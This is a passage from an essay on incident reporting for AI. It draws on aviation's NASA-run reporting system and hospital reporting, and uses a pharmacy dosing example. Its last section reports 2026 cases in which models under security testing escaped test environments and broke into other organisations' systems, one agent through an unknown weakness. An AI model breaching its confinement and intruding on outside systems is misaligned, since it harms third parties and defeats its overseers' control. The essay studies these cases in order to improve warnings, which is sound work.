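It is hard to use one reporting system for both punishment and learning because people who fear punishment are less open about mistakes, which is why many companies keep their postmortems blameless. Wei and Heim found that few systems try to do both. A sensible arrangement for AI would require reports of serious harm and provide a separate, protected channel for near misses. A pharmacy, for example, would have to report a patient's death involving its AI system to a regulator, but its engineers could describe a close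 call to an agency with no power to punish them.

### What aviation can and cannot prove

Aviation has a protected channel for reporting incidents, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It began in the mid-1970s, after a December 1974 crash near Washington killed all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, pilots at another airline had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same high ground. Their airline warned its own pilots but had no reliable way to warn pilots at other airlines.

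Pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff can now describe such events to the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing the reports. With some exceptions, the Federal Aviation Administration, which does regulate airlines, can't use the reports to punish people. The system has received more than two million reports. Wei and Heim report that it regularly produces warnings about hazards and has provided information that other sources did not.

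McGregor (2020) notes that aviation deaths per passenger-mile had fallen 81-fold since 1970, and attributes part of the decline to the industry's practice of examining its failures. Reporting and investigation have identified particular hazards and given engineers reasons to change particular designs. But aircraft, navigation equipment and training also improved over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the decline came from the incident records alone.

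Findings also lead to repairs more reliably in aviation. Investigators can examine flight recorders and wreckage. Many airlines fly the same model of aircraft, and regulators can order all of them to fix a dangerous part. Someone who reads about an incident at one pharmacy in a database cannot order another pharmacy to fix the same problem.

Copying aviation's reporting system may not be enough to get AI companies to take part. American railways created a similar programme, also with NASA receiving the reports, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. AI companies might be just as reluctant, since they compete closely and already guard information about their models and training data. Wei and Heim also note that labour unions help run some of aviation's other voluntary schemes, and that AI companies have almost no unions.

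### Why medical reporting disappointed people

Hospitals also adopted incident reporting on a large scale, partly to imitate aviation. Carl Macrae, who has studied safety in both fields, argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that health services had put too much effort into collecting reports and too little into investigating and acting on them. Staff who reported a problem often saw no result, which gave them less reason to report the next one.

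A large number of reports can also mislead. A hospital with 1,000 reports a year may be more dangerous than one with 100, or its nurses may be more willing to admit mistakes. Some staff stay silent even when reporting is anonymous because they fear being identified. Wei and Heim warn that a very low reporting threshold can overwhelm the people who read the reports, while a vague one leaves staff unsure what to send.

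Reports of medical incidents have been useful. In one emergency department study, healthcare workers' reports were the most likely to reveal new incidents, but patients, relatives and risk managers added others. Compulsory reports from manufacturers provide most of the information in the FDA's central database.

The pharmacy's 75 wrong doses illustrate the problem Macrae described. An investigator with access to the original record could find the parser's fault from a single case, but the fault could go undiscovered for a year if all the database held was 75 short reports of a "wrong dose". For a software defect, an agency should usually focus on investigating the first few cases and warning other users of the same component.

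### Evidence that AI records prevent repeats

There is less evidence that AI incident databases prevent repeats. McGregor's 2026 article credits his organisation's work with helping thousands of researchers, educators and engineers build better and safer systems. The article does not name a system whose design changed because of a database entry, and the examples in his 2020 paper are hypothetical. Wei and Heim credit the databases with inspiring research and raising awareness, but consider the process of learning from AI incidents immature.

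An incident record can prevent a failure without anyone noticing, because if an engineer reads it and adds a range check that prevents a similar failure, there is no new incident to report. Developers could make this easier to trace by writing the incident's number beside any requirement or test added because of it. Researchers could then count these changes and check whether the new tests caught any defects.

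Researchers could also run an experiment in which, for example, 40 teams design the same medical assistant. Half the teams would receive relevant incident records, and the other half would spend the same time on an ordinary review. The researchers would plant several known defects and count how many each team found. This would test the last two steps of the process, finding a record and acting on it, without waiting for patients to be harmed.

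### One contractor and several AI companies

A series of failures in 2026 is a real case for testing whether sharing incident records could have helped. While companies were testing their models' computer security skills, before any customer was involved, models that should have been confined to a test environment reached the internet and gained access to other organisations' systems.

Several of the tests came from a contractor called Irregular. Public reports give this sequence:

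| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest intrusion that Anthropic later disclosed took place |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face |
| Late July | Irregular told Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about breaches during its tests |
| End of July | Anthropic disclosed intrusions at three organisations |
| 5 August | Meta disclosed an intrusion |
| 7 August | Irregular would not say whether other clients were affected |
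| September | Google became the last of the four companies to disclose |

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports Irregular's claim that the breaches at all four companies shared one underlying issue. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) attributes the breaches at Anthropic and Meta to configuration errors that left models with internet access. Irregular told Pardesi and Dey that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" Anthropic had disclosed the week before.

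OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face seems to have been a separate event. An agent escaped its test environment through a previously unknown weakness, so fixing Irregular's configuration would not have prevented it.

According to Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026), two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure had not detected the activity until Anthropic told them. OpenAI detected the Hugging Face intrusion only after it had been contained. Anthropic later widened its search of test transcripts. Stan's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) reports that the company eventually identified four tests, all built by the same partner, in which its models had reached the open internet.

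An incident database could have helped in April only if somebody had noticed the first intrusion. If Anthropic or Irregular had noticed it and told the other clients, those clients would have received a warning about three months earlier than they did, and could have used that time to check their test environments. This might have prevented some of the later breaches caused by the same fault. Meta did not disclose the date of its test, so its breach may have happened before any such warning.

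By late July, Irregular had privately told all four companies about the problem, so the other three already knew when Google later disclosed it publicly. The delay in public disclosure mattered more to people outside that group, including other companies that run similar tests and organisations whose systems might have been affected. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked Irregular whether any other clients had experienced the problem. A spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and gave no further details.

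Companies may have good reasons to wait before publishing, since they need to warn the affected organisations first and an early account may be wrong or help an attacker. But they can share a useful warning without describing how a model gained access. A message such as "Check that your test machines cannot reach the internet, even if the contractor says they are isolated" would have been enough for other companies to inspect their own systems.

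The legal reporting duties would probably not have produced that warning. Article 73 covers high-risk systems on the EU market, and these were tests. California's definition mostly requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the public accounts mention none. The EU's separate rules for the largest general-purpose models might apply, depending on how serious the breaches were.

A database would also need to make the connection between the companies easy to find. The models were different, so the cases would not be variants of one incident under McGregor and colleagues' definition. An engineer could read about Anthropic's models and miss the entry about Meta's. If each entry named the contractor and the test environment, a search for either would return both cases. Similarly, a search for the supplier's record format could lead the second pharmacy to the first one's parser.

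Irregular said in August that it was writing a white paper on how to contain models during security tests. The paper could also help companies that have never used Irregular, especially if it includes a simple test for unintended internet access that they can run before each evaluation.
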